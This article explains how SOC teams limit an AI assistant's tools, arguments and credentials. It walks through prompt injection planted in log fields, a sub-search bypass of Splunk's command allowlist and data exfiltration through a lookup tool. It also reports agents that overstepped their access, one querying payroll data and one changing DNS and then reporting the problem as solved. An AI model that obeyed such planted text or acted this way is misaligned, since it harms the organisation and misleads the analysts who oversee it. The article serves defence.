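# Tool allowlisting and capability minimisation for security-operations AI assistants

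## What a security-operations assistant does and what its tools reach

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Some of these teams now work with an AI assistant, a language model that reads security alerts and can often call software tools to search logs, look up a suspicious address or disable an account. Tool allowlisting means giving the assistant a short, fixed list of tools and refusing every other call. It is part of a wider aim, capability minimisation, which means limiting what the assistant can do to what its task needs. What a SOC gains or loses from these limits depends on its work, most of which can be illustrated with a single alert.

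### One alert, handled by a person

Suppose an employee's account signs in at 3 a.m. from an unregistered device in a country where the company has no office. A few minutes earlier, the same IP address made a burst of failed sign-in attempts under various usernames. Each of these events leaves a line in a log.

Those lines go to the SIEM (security information and event management), the system that stores logs from many sources, makes them searchable and raises alerts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains that the SIEM generates alerts by comparing incoming log data with a baseline of ordinary activity and applying rules and filters to it. Here a rule about unfamiliar locations matches, and an alert enters the SOC's queue.

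An analyst then triages the alert, working out whether it is real, how urgent it is and who should deal with it. Much of the difficulty is volume. The same guidance warns that security teams tend to collect too much data, and rules that run over too much data produce false positives, which are alerts with no attack behind them. Analysts who see too many of these develop "alert fatigue" and miss the real alert or get to it late. This problem is a large part of why AI assistants appeal to security teams.

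For a familiar kind of alert, the analyst follows a runbook, a written procedure. Microsoft's *How To*, a guide to investigating risky sign-ins, reads much like one. The analyst compares the sign-in's application, device, location, internet address and user agent string (the text a browser sends to identify itself, hereafter the browser string) with the user's past activity. She checks the SIEM for related alerts. She asks the employee whether he recognises the sign-in, bearing in mind that an intruder may be reading his email or chat. If he has just travelled to the country the sign-in came from, or if the address belongs to a company-approved VPN, the guide advises marking the sign-in as safe. If someone else made it, she confirms the compromise, resets the password and, where the attacker could get around a reset, blocks the account. A third verdict covers activity that is real but harmless,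 such as a penetration test the company ordered. She then writes up what she found and closes the alert.

Resetting the password and blocking the account are response actions, changes made to stop an attack. Software has carried out some of these for years without any language model. The Australian guidance calls such software SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response. It runs steps that people wrote in advance, such as quarantining a machine, blocking traffic or revoking credentials. The Centre warns that a badly configured platform can mistake normal behaviour for an incident and cut off a system people need, and it considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team. Still, the people who wrote the automation can read every step it will take, which they can't do when a language model picks the next step.

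### The same alert, handled with an assistant

A model without tools can only advise. It lists the steps, and the user carries them out (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider* (Patel, 2025) describes the "AI analyst" that a SOC deploys as having three parts: a language model connected to the SIEM and other security systems, a set of tools, and one or more service accounts (accounts that belong to software) with real permissions.

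A tool, in this sense, is a function that ordinary software offers to the model, with a name, a description and a list of arguments. The parts work together in a loop:

1. The application sends the model the alert, its instructions and the list of available tools.
2. The model writes out a request that names one tool and fills in its arguments, for example a SIEM search for all sign-ins by this user over the last thirty days.
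3. The application runs the search, using the service account's credentials.
4. The application adds the result to the text in front of the model and calls the model again.

The loop repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another request. For the sign-in at three in the morning, it might repeat six times. The model fetches the details of the alert, then the runbook for unfamiliar sign-ins. It searches the user's history, then all other activity from the same address. It looks the address up in a threat-intelligence database (a collection of addresses, domains and files that other defenders have tied to attacks). Last, it adds a note to the case saying that the device is unregistered and there is no record of travel, and recommending that the account be disabled. The model can disable the account itself only if it has a tool that allows it.

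Step 2 produces only text. The model cannot itself search a log or disable an account. Every effect on the outside world happens in step 3, in software that people can restrict. Step 4 matters just as much because whatever the tool returns becomes part of the input for the model's next choice.

Many applications now build this loop on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. In its announcement of the July 2026 version, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Microsoft, which offers MCP access to its own SIEM, describes three components: a host (the AI application), a client inside the host that maintains the connection, and a server (the program that offers the tools). Under the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client asks a server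 for its list of tools, and the server replies with their names, descriptions and a formal schema of the arguments each one takes. When the model selects a tool, the client sends its name and arguments to the server and passes back the result. The server may return a shorter list to a caller with weaker credentials. It must validate inputs and control access, and the specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. Whoever runs the host and the servers still decides how many tools to offer and how powerful they should be.

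### Attackers write part of the evidence

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in data that a model will read, such as a web page, an email or a database record, to steer the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues, among others, with introducing the idea. The attacker needs no access to the conversation between the user and the assistant. The attack works because the model receives its instructions and its evidence as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

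In most settings, an attacker has to find a way to get malicious text in front of the model. In a SOC, the assistant already reads logs of what outsiders send, and outsiders choose much of the wording. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, list the fields an attacker can fill in: the web address he requests, the browser string, the request body, the domain names he looks up and the username he tries. He needs no password or foothold inside the network. A request that probes for a weakness can also carry an instruction to ignore the probe, and the defender's systems will log both.

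LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* shows how easily an attacker can plant instructions in logs that a model reads. The security firm's consultant put an instruction into the browser string of a web request and another into the username of a failed server login, then asked a model to summarise each log. Both summaries gave a false source address without mentioning the change. His third test used failed Windows sign-ins, which anyone who can reach the machine can generate. The documentation he found limited usernames to 20 characters, but Windows logged all 120 that he sent and another 120 in the domain field, leaving ample room for a paragraph of instructions. The summary wrongly attributed that event to an unrelated payroll workstation. LevelBlue later reported that Microsoft did not consider the matter serious enough for immediate servicing. The post shows one successful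 run of each attack, using unnamed models and a bare two-sentence prompt, so it proves that the attacks can work but not how often. In Pandey and Bhujang's more systematic tests, attacks succeeded anywhere from never to nearly always, depending on the wording and the task. An advisory by the security company Tenable describes an attack of this kind on a commercial product, in which a browser string reached Google's Gemini Cloud Assist through a log.

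In the alert, one of the failed attempts before the sign-in has a username made up of a few ordinary letters followed by a sentence stating that the address belongs to an approved company VPN and that the case should be closed as safe. The runbook does tell analysts to close such cases. When the assistant searches for everything from that address, the results include this username, and the model reads it just before deciding what to do next. If the assistant can only search, the worst outcome is a wrong summary, which Pandey and Bhujang point out can delay containment or mislead the analyst. If it has more tools, an attacker can use the username field to request more harmful actions.

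### Twelve tools

How much more depends on the list. The table sets out an invented but plausible assistant, which serves as the example from here on.

| Group | Tool | What one call does |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | SIEM search | Returns log lines that match a query |
| Reads | Alert details | Returns the full record of one alert |
| Reads | Runbook lookup | Returns the procedure for a kind of alert |
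| Reads | Threat-intelligence lookup | Returns what outside databases hold on an address, domain or file |
| Reads | Asset-owner lookup | Returns the person responsible for a machine |
| Makes a reversible change | Add case note | Adds text to the record of a case |
| Makes a reversible change | Isolate host | Cuts one machine off from the network |
| Makes a reversible change | Disable user | Stops one account from signing in |
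| Powerful | Shell | Runs any command on a server |
| Powerful | Cloud administration | Creates, changes or deletes resources in the company's cloud account |
| Powerful | Production database | Reads and writes the live data behind the company's services |
| Powerful | Email | Reads and sends mail from a company address |

Disconnecting a machine or disabling an account is reversible in the sense that an administrator can undo it in minutes, but undoing it doesn't recover the hours lost if the machine was running the payroll on payday.

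The assistant needs none of the last four tools to handle the sign-in alert. Teams add them for understandable reasons, such as an analyst once wanting a file from a suspect laptop or a setting checked in the cloud console. Patel describes pilots that start with broad roles "just for testing" and are still running with the same permissions six months later.

With the shell, the assistant could do anything the server's operating system allows its account to do. It could read stored passwords, copy files to an outside machine, install software or delete the logs under investigation. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software security risks, uses the shell as its example of an open-ended tool. A developer who gives the model a shell only so that it can write a file also gives it access to every other command. A similar problem has already occurred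 outside the SOC. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites work by Maloyan and colleagues on a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, where text in a project's files led the assistant to run an attacker's commands.

Cloud administration reaches further because it covers both the machines and the rules about who may use them. A misled assistant could create an account for the attacker, open a firewall or delete servers. It could also change the company's DNS records, which direct its web traffic and email. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reported that researchers at the security firm Tenet demonstrated such a DNS change in August 2026. A firewall blocked their request and logged it word for word. When an analyst asked an assistant to review blocked requests, it read the log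 entry, pointed the company's domain at the attacker and reported the problem as solved.

The production database often holds the data an attacker wants. With read access, a misled assistant can copy customer records into its own text, and another tool can then send them to the attacker. With write access, it can also alter or delete records. A change to a supplier's bank details, for example, may go unnoticed for far longer than a deletion.

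An email tool can send data outside the organisation. OWASP describes an assistant that only needs to summarise incoming mail but uses a plugin that can also send it. A crafted message gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. In a SOC, the forwarded mail could contain log extracts or the state of the investigation. The attacker could also use the assistant to email employees from an address they trust and ask for their passwords. Because the tool also reads mail, it gives outsiders another place to put instructions for the assistant.

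### Limits on tools, arguments and credentials

A SOC can restrict all this at three points in the loop. One is the set of available tools, which a tool allowlist limits. If the application offers no shell, a request for one matches no tool and returns an error, no matter what log line prompted it.

An allowlist can also limit the arguments that a tool accepts. The disable-user tool might accept only the account in the current alert, and never an administrator's. SIEM search might reject queries that reach back more than ninety days. How much there is to restrict depends on the tool's design. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a tool called execute_sql, which takes a database query as a free-text argument. Even on a short allowlist, this one entry can permit every operation the database supports.

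The remaining place is the credential, the account that the software in step 3 uses. OWASP gives the example of a tool meant only for reading that connects to its database with an account that can also insert, update and delete. The fix is to remove those rights in the database itself, where nothing the model writes can restore them. Credentials matter even when there is no attacker. Patel describes an AI analyst at a large financial firm that queried HR and payroll data without approval during a phishing investigation. A vague prompt had sent it looking for context on an employee, and its access allowed the queries. Patel doesn't name the firm, so nobody can check the story.

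A tool can perform an action only if its arguments can express it and its credential permits it. For example, execute_sql cannot delete a customer record when it runs under a read-only account. A narrow order-lookup tool cannot delete one either, even if it is carelessly run under an administrator's account, as long as its code has no exploitable flaw. Capability minimisation restricts tool names, arguments and credentials, while an allowlist alone restricts only the names.

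OWASP divides the subject slightly differently, into excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. Functionality covers both the choice of tools and what they accept, and permissions correspond to credentials. Autonomy concerns whether a person must approve a high-impact call before it runs, which is a separate control that can be added to an allowlist of any length. OWASP groups all three under "excessive agency", which rose from sixth place to third in its 2026 ranking of risks in language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

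## Why fewer tools mean a smaller attack surface

The attack surface of an assistant is the set of actions and data an attacker could reach by steering it. Removing tools usually shrinks that set. This reasoning dates back about fifty years to large shared computers, whose owners couldn't fully trust either the programs they ran or the users they ran them for. It applies well to a SOC, but is complicated by the fact that the assistant can follow instructions in ordinary text.

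### Least privilege and refusal by default

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) reports that testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems and had succeeded every time, even where the designers had made security a priority. Security is hard to achieve partly because a secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, and to prove that it does, someone would have to think of every possible threat in advance. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, the paper offers eight design principles that should make flaws rarer and less serious. Two of these principles provide most of the argument for a tool allowlist.

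Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Its main benefit is limiting the damage when something goes wrong. It also leaves privileged programs fewer ways to interact, which makes improper use of a privilege less likely. When someone does misuse a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check. If a log archive disappears and the assistant never had a way to delete anything, they can rule out the assistant.

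The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, so a user complains and an administrator fixes it. A mistake in a list of prohibitions allows something it shouldn't, and nobody complains because ordinary work never uses that access. Large systems also contain things that nobody thought about when writing the rules. Suppose a vendor updates its SIEM server and adds a tool that deletes saved searches. An assistant with a list of forbidden tools can call the new tool the same day, while one with a list of approved tools can't call it until someone adds it to the list.

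Saltzer and Schroeder call their principles warnings rather than absolute rules. A team can use least privilege to check whether its assistant has more access than its job requires, but not to decide what that job should be. A SOC that wants attacks contained overnight will consider the disable-user tool necessary, while one that only wants summaries for the morning shift will not.

### The confused deputy

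*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its users a compiler that kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

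Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write users' output to that directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files too. Each new clause in the rules opened a hole in a secure program, while added restrictions broke legitimate programs. Eventually the condition for opening a file contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

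The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. The fault lay in the compiler's authority, which came from both the user who ran it and the engineers who installed it. When the compiler wrote a file, it had no way to specify which authority to use, so as a deputy for both parties, it could use one party's authority while acting for the other.

This is possible because of what *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls ambient authority, which is authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone authorised to enter. If a stranger talks an authorised person into walking up to the wrong door, it still opens.

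When the model in a SOC assistant writes a request to disable an account, the surrounding software usually attaches the service account's credentials, whatever prompted the request. In the sign-in alert example, the intruder cannot disable accounts himself, but he can write a username that asks for the security manager's account to be disabled. If the model complies, the directory system receives a valid request from an authorised account. Iyer and Babu (2026) therefore call language-model agents "confused deputies by construction" in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*.

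The assistant is more vulnerable than the compiler. At Tymshare the user could choose only which file the compiler wrote debugging output to, because the compiler's code fixed the action. An attacker can use a line in a log to suggest both the target and the action, because the model picks its next tool based on the text it is given. The length of the tool list therefore matters much more for a language model than it did for the compiler, because the attacker can choose from that list.

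Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies one resource and grants permission to use it. This sense of the word is older and narrower than the one in "capability minimisation". The user would hand the compiler a token for his output file instead of typing a name. He couldn't point the compiler at the billing file because he holds no token for it.

The nearest equivalent in a SOC is a disable-user tool with no free-text argument, which the application ties to the account in the current alert. The model can then decide whether to disable that account but can't choose a different one. This helps a good deal but not completely, because an attacker can influence which accounts raise alerts just by making enough failed sign-in attempts.

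Miller and colleagues also point out that least privilege depends on how finely a system can divide its permissions. Access control lists normally grant permissions to user accounts, so everything that runs under an account gets the same ones. Ideally, each running copy of a program would have its own. If a SOC runs every investigation through one service account and grants it access to payroll records for a fraud case in March, a phishing case in April has that access too.

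### Three kinds of excess

OWASP divides excessive agency into excess functionality, permissions and autonomy, which gives teams a way to check whether they follow these principles. Its guidance applies the division to an email assistant that only needs to summarise incoming mail. The developer can remove excess functionality by choosing a plugin that has no send function, excess permissions by connecting to the mail service through a read-only session, or excess autonomy by requiring the user to press "send" on every draft.

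Any of these controls would stop the crafted message from getting the inbox forwarded to a stranger, but they fail in different ways, so there is good reason to use more than one. A plugin may gain a send function in an update, a session may allow more than its label suggests, and a person who has approved two hundred harmless drafts may approve the next one without reading it.

Excessive agency can cause damage without an attacker. OWASP defines it by its result, a damaging action that follows unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever caused that output. The listed causes include invented facts, badly worded prompts and poor models, as well as planted instructions and compromised tools. Patel's AI analyst, which went through payroll data because of a vague prompt, would qualify. This strengthens the case for least privilege, because defences that look for malicious text won't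 stop a colleague's badly worded request, while removing a tool prevents its misuse in both cases.

The same guidance separates measures that prevent damage from those that only limit it, and puts logging and rate limits in the second group. For example, a limit of two disabled accounts per hour does not protect the first two people whose accounts are wrongly disabled. The guidance also advises developers to have the downstream system, rather than the model, decide whether an action is allowed. This is another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object.

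In December, OWASP (2025) released a separate list of risks for AI agents that includes tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list's guiding principle as "least agency", meaning that an agent should get only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. OWASP (2026) claims to have used research from thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition of its language-model list, but Infosecurity Magazine attributes the rise of excessive agency on that list to how practitioners see the threat. The higher rank is therefore good evidence that practitioners worry more about excessive agency, but weaker evidence that it happens more often.

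### Counting the risky tools

None of this puts a number on the difference between a long list and a short one. Iyer and Babu propose three measures that do. They first give every tool one of three risk labels:

- **Low:** the tool only reads, or its effects stay within the agent's own working state.
- **Medium:** the tool changes something the user owns, but reversibly or with limited reach.
- **High:** the tool does something irreversible, something visible outside, or something that transfers value, such as sending money.

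Borderline tools get the higher label. According to the paper, this may add an unnecessary authorisation step, but a label that is too low can expose a dangerous tool.

The first measure is the number of tools visible to the model with a medium or high label, which the paper calls risk-bearing tools. The second is a weighted count, which adds 0 for each low-risk tool, 1 for each medium one and 4 for each high one. Here are both for the twelve-tool assistant, and for a shorter version that keeps only the five readers and the case note:

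| Group | Label and weight | All twelve tools | Six tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Low, 0 | 5 tools × 0 = 0 | 5 tools × 0 = 0 |
| Makes a reversible change | Medium, 1 | 3 tools × 1 = 3 | 1 tool × 1 = 1 |
| Powerful | High, 4 | 4 tools × 4 = 16 | none |
| **Risk-bearing tools** | | **7** | **1** |
| **Weighted count** | | **19** | **1** |

The third measure, unauthorised exposure, counts the risk-bearing tools that are visible before all the conditions for authorising their use are met. Suppose that adding a case note requires only an open case, disabling a user or isolating a host requires an analyst's confirmation, and each powerful tool requires an approved change request. When the twelve-tool assistant reads the attacker's username, the case is open but nobody has confirmed or approved anything, so six tools are exposed. If the analyst then confirms that the account should be disabled,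 the count drops to five, although the same seven risk-bearing tools remain visible to the model. With the short list, the count is zero throughout.

This third number matters most to Iyer and Babu, whose method changes which tools are visible at each step and withholds a risky tool until a trusted source has authorised it. A fixed allowlist is cruder because it sets the available tools once, for every alert and every step.

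The weights are less reliable than the labels. The paper uses 4 as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step count for more than two medium ones, but 3 would do that too, and the twelve tools would then score 15 instead of 19. The paper treats the exact value as unimportant as long as the order holds and the weight rises steeply at the top level. A drop from 19 to 1 therefore means that the team has removed the tools that can do the most harm, not that the assistant is nineteen times safer.

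### Where the count misleads

The threat-intelligence lookup has a low label because it only reads. But if it queries an outside service, it also sends that service text written by the model. A planted instruction could tell the model to look up a web address with an employee's name or an internal password added to the end. The service would then receive that text. If the service also visits the address, and the attacker owns the domain, the attacker can read the text in the server's log.

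The paper's rubric gives a high label to an action visible from outside. Relabelling the lookup accordingly raises the short list from 1 risk-bearing tool and a weight of 1 to 2 risk-bearing tools and a weight of 5. This fivefold increase in weight comes from assessing one tool more closely, not from any change to the assistant. The assistant lacked what Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls confinement, which means letting a program use data while ensuring that it can't release them. A SOC can get closer to confinement by keeping a local copy of the threat-intelligence database, or by having the application copy the address from the alert so that the model doesn't control the text of the query.

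The measure leaves out another risk of read access because it scores tools by what they change, and the danger of a search tool usually lies in what it can find. SIEM search scores zero whether it covers a week of firewall logs or every email the company has archived.

Keeping a shell can undo the benefit of removing other tools. Suppose the team removes cloud administration, the production database and email from the twelve-tool assistant, but keeps the shell because an analyst likes it. The number of risk-bearing tools falls from 7 to 4, and the weight from 19 to 7. But if the server behind the shell has the cloud provider's command-line program, a database client and a mail program, with working credentials for each, the model can still do everything it could before. Conversely, if a developer replaces a general database tool with five narrow ones that each change one type of record, the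 count rises by four even though an attacker can do less.

A count of tools is therefore of little use for comparing two lists made of different kinds of tools. It is more reliable when one list is part of the other and neither the arguments nor the credentials have changed. An attacker can then do everything with the longer list that he can do with the shorter one, so removing a tool never gives him a new action, whatever weights are used. The step from twelve tools to six removes tools in this way, so its benefit doesn't depend on the labels being right.

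### The rule against three capabilities together

In the leak through the lookup tool, SIEM search found the data and the lookup tool sent it out. With their original labels, both tools score zero, and so does the pair. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that a tool that is harmless alone may be dangerous in a sequence, and that labels for single tools don't capture this.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives a rule of thumb in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. It can then read an attacker's instructions, collect the data the attacker wants and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

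Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta's rule is that the agent should be supervised, for example by requiring a person's approval.

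This rule is awkward for a SOC because its assistant needs the first two properties to do its job. Outsiders write part of the logs, and the logs are full of internal names, addresses and habits. The assistant therefore reaches the rule's limit before it has any response actions. Under Willison's version, the six-tool assistant passes only if the lookup can't send data out and the case notes stay inside the company. The second condition is easy to overlook, but some SOCs work for outside customers, and a note that a customer can read is outward communication.

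The two versions differ on sabotage. Willison's is about stolen data, so it doesn't rule out an assistant that can't send anything out but can disconnect the payroll server. Meta's third property includes changes of state, so it covers the disconnection and, on a strict reading, the case note too. On that reading, the six-tool assistant would have all three properties and need supervision, which an analyst who reviews each case before acting could plausibly provide.

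Both versions give only a yes or a no, so neither can distinguish a case-note tool from a shell. The weighted count can, but it doesn't track how data moves from one tool to the next. A team reviewing a tool list therefore has reason to use both the weighted count and a yes-or-no check.

### What an absent tool guarantees

Nobody can get a model to misuse a tool it can't reach, whatever the model and however the attack is worded. Instructions or training that teach a model to refuse can only make misuse less likely, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until something works.

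However, "can't reach" has to be literally true. Iyer and Babu assume that the software running the tools rejects every call outside the visible list, even when the model gets the name right. A tool that the application leaves out of the descriptions it sends to the model, but would still run on request, is only hidden. The remaining tools must also offer no way around this restriction, which is why removing the database tool accomplishes so little while the shell remains.

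The tools that stay on the list can still do harm. Iyer and Babu identify several problems that their own, stricter method doesn't prevent: bad arguments to a permitted tool, misuse of a tool after someone has properly authorised it, and planted instructions that manipulate low-risk tools. In the sign-in example, the attacker might use the username to persuade the model to search only the hour before the intrusion. The search would work as designed and find nothing. If the model then writes "no further activity" in a case note, the next assistant to open the case treats the false finding as a colleague's work.

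An attacker also doesn't always need a tool. When an assistant handles payments, the harm comes when money moves, so withholding the payment tool prevents it. But a SOC assistant's main product is a judgement about whether an alert is real, and the intruder in the example mostly wants that judgement to be "safe". An assistant with only five readers has a weighted count of zero and can still produce that judgement. The analyst who relies on the summary then closes the case under her own account, which the assistant's allowlist doesn't restrict. She, rather than the assistant, is now using the company's authority to act on an outsider's words. Unlike the compiler, she can check the raw log, but the SOC brought in the assistant so that she wouldn't have to do that for every alert.

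## How a tool allowlist is built and enforced

A list of approved tools protects a SOC only if software blocks every other call. That software is usually a gateway between the model and its tools, which checks each call against the allowlist and the rules for its arguments. A well-built system also checks the call in several other places. In the investigation of the 3 a.m. sign-in, for example, the model queries the SIEM for all sign-ins by the employee's account, j.ortega, over the last thirty days.

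### The checks on one search

Before the model writes anything, the application collects the descriptions of all the tools that the MCP servers offer, removes those that aren't on the allowlist and shows the model the rest. This first limit only hides the other tools. The model could still try to call one, because a log line can supply its name and common names are easy to guess.

The gateway therefore checks the name again when the request arrives. It should also check which server the tool belongs to, since two servers can each offer a tool called search_logs. Splunk, which makes a widely used SIEM, has an MCP server in which a role without access to a tool can neither see it in the list nor call it (Radidiya, *Splunk MCP Server 2.0*).

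The arguments of a call also need checking. A schema can require the account to be text and the number of days to be a whole number, but text can contain almost anything. For example, an MCP server for Azure Data Explorer, a Microsoft log database, had three tools that copied the table name they received straight into a query, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-33980 Detail*, an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2327* gives examples of what a caller could send instead of a table name, including a query for passwords stored in another table and a command to delete a table. All three tools looked like harmless ways to inspect a table, so a careful team could easily have approved them. A gateway that compared the argument with a list of real table names would have refused these values.

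The tool's server then attaches a credential to the search. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-33980* points out that the injected commands in the Azure case ran with the privileges of the server's own connection. With a read-only connection, the deletion would have failed despite the missing argument check. The credential should also expire quickly, so that a stolen copy soon becomes useless. AWS describes how an agent can request temporary credentials with a policy that reduces its usual permissions, and use separate credentials for each MCP connection. An attacker who takes over the threat-intelligence connection then doesn't get credentials for the SIEM.

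It is less settled whose credential this should be. Splunk's server runs each tool as the user who called it, so an assistant sees exactly what its analyst sees. Administrators then don't have to maintain a second set of permissions, but a model that reads attackers' text gets all the access of a senior analyst. Vinay Thakker, a technology executive interviewed in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, rules out borrowing a person's login. He would give the agent its own identity and, when it works for one person, attach that person's identity to each request, so the agent can do only what both are allowed to. An assistant that triages the whole team's queue would run under its own identity alone. Thakker also objects that a borrowed login makes the agent's actions look like the person's in the logs. Splunk deals with this by labelling searches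 from its MCP server in the audit log.

The SIEM now checks whether the credential may read the sign-in log. This second check is needed because gateways have bugs. If the assistant's account has an administrator role, one such bug exposes every log the company keeps.

The last check applies to the results. Splunk's *MCP Server REST command support* sets limits of 1,000 events and 60 seconds per query. Without such limits, one careless search can slow the SIEM for everyone and fill the model's input with attacker-written text. The tool can also remove fields that the investigation doesn't need, such as session tokens.

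However, an attacker can use a row limit to hide a successful sign-in. If he also makes two thousand failed attempts, the successful one may not be among the thousand rows the model receives. The tool should therefore return the total count and a warning that rows are missing, or summarise the sign-ins before applying the limit.

### Why a system prompt enforces nothing

Writing "use only the approved tools" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application gives the model, does not provide the same protection. If the model still outputs a request for a shell, the application runs it because no code checks the request against that instruction.

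Prompting can still reduce how often attacks succeed. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested a simple prompting defence that repeats the user's request to keep the model on task. With Qwen3-max, it cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 9.6% on a benchmark of planted instructions. On a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, the rate fell only from 76.3% to 72.1%. A SOC may welcome either reduction, but an attacker who can fail a sign-in a thousand times a night can still succeed even if each attempt has low odds.

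In September 2026, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and AWS published guidance for companies running or building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes its central rule: "The model is never the control." The guidance describes default-deny at the point where an agent invokes a tool as the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. A policy engine evaluates every call and refuses it unless a rule permits it. The guidance names two such engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent, and also recommends sending high-impact actions to a person, however confident the system is.

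The same rule applies to data. The paper recommends that the system limit each query to what the user may see and filter the results before they reach the model. Telling the model to keep a record secret after it has read it leaves the record in the model's input, where a persuasive user can ask for it.

The default-deny guidance rests on argument and experience, and the article reports no test of it. AWS also sells products that implement default-deny. Cloud Security Alliance's *Security for AI building not security for AI buildings* describes an AWS service that lets a team deny all tools by default and then allow individual ones with Cedar rules. Still, the argument applies Saltzer and Schroeder's case for fail-safe defaults to tool calls, and it doesn't depend on which vendor's engine a team uses.

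Default-deny also has to cover gateway failures. If the gateway can't load its list, it should refuse all calls, so a broken configuration file can stop the assistant at night. A SOC that can't accept this needs people who can take over the queue. Letting calls through instead would give an attacker a reason to make the gateway fail. The assistant must also be unable to edit the list. Thakker includes this among the ten rules he would write for a coding agent, and he wants the software around the model to enforce all of them.

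### Read-only searches that aren't

SIEM search looks like the safest entry on the list. But SIEM query languages do more than search. In Splunk's, an analyst chains commands together, passing the results of one to the next, and some of these commands change things. Splunk's *Commands that trigger SPL safeguards* lists fourteen built-in commands that it considers risky. They fall into roughly four groups:

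| What the command can do | Commands on Splunk's list |
|---|---|
| Write results to an index, a file or a lookup table | collect, mcollect, meventcollect, tscollect, outputcsv, outputlookup, dump |
| Remove events from future searches | delete |
| Send email or trigger an alert action | sendemail, sendalert |
| Run scripts or further searches | script, run, runshellscript, map |

If the company keeps its approved VPN addresses in a lookup table, a misled assistant that can use outputlookup could add the intruder's address to it. Every later investigation, by a person or by the assistant, would then wrongly find that the address belongs to the company. With sendemail, a search could email its results outside the company, even though the assistant has no email tool.

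Other languages have their own exceptions. Kusto, the language of Microsoft's SIEM, has an operator called externaldata that reads a file from a storage address written into the query. Splunk's MCP server allows the rest command, which fetches settings and other internal information, but restricts it to Splunk's own addresses.

Splunk's safeguard for risky commands is designed for people. Splunk's *SPL safeguards for risky commands* explains that a warning appears in the web interface and the user can accept the risk and run the search anyway. Splunk also checks the user's role, but this helps only if someone has configured it. The sendalert and dump commands each require a special permission, but the standard "user" and "power" roles receive both permissions automatically. An assistant whose service account has the ordinary user role can therefore use either command, unless something else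 stops it.

Splunk's MCP server adds that extra barrier by comparing every query with an allowlist of safe commands. Administrators can add commands to this list but can't change the defaults. An early version of the check had a hole. Splunk (2025) disclosed that a user could get past it by placing commands in a sub-search, which is a query inside another query, as in this invented example:

```
index=signins account=j.ortega
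    [ search index=vpn | outputlookup approved_vpn.csv ]
```

The inner search writes to the table, although the outer one only reads. Splunk rated the flaw as medium severity and fixed it in version 0.2.4. The flaw is a good reason for a checker to parse the whole query, as the SIEM does, instead of looking for forbidden or permitted words. It is also a reason to remove the account's write permissions, so that if the checker misses a sub-search that writes, the permission check still blocks it.

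### Free-form and saved queries

A team can avoid most of this checking by not letting the model write queries at all. A person writes and tests a query in advance, and the model only chooses it by name and fills in a few values. For the sign-in alert, the two designs look like this:

```
Free-form:  siem_search("index=signins account=j.ortega earliest=-30d")
Saved:      siem_search(query = sign_ins_for_account, account = "j.ortega")
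```

When the model writes a free-form query, the gateway has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. If the query is saved instead, a reviewer reads it once, and the gateway only has to check that j.ortega is a valid account name. The saved query also fixes the tables, so the model can't use it to read the mail archive instead of the sign-in log. Splunk's *MCP Server tools* shows that the company added a beta tool for saved searches to its MCP server in April 2026, alongside the free-form one.

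Splunk's saved queries still let the caller substitute values into the text and override the time range. If the substitution inserts the model's text unchanged, a value containing query commands can change the query, as the table names did in the Azure server. The gateway must therefore still check each value, and the query should treat it only as data.

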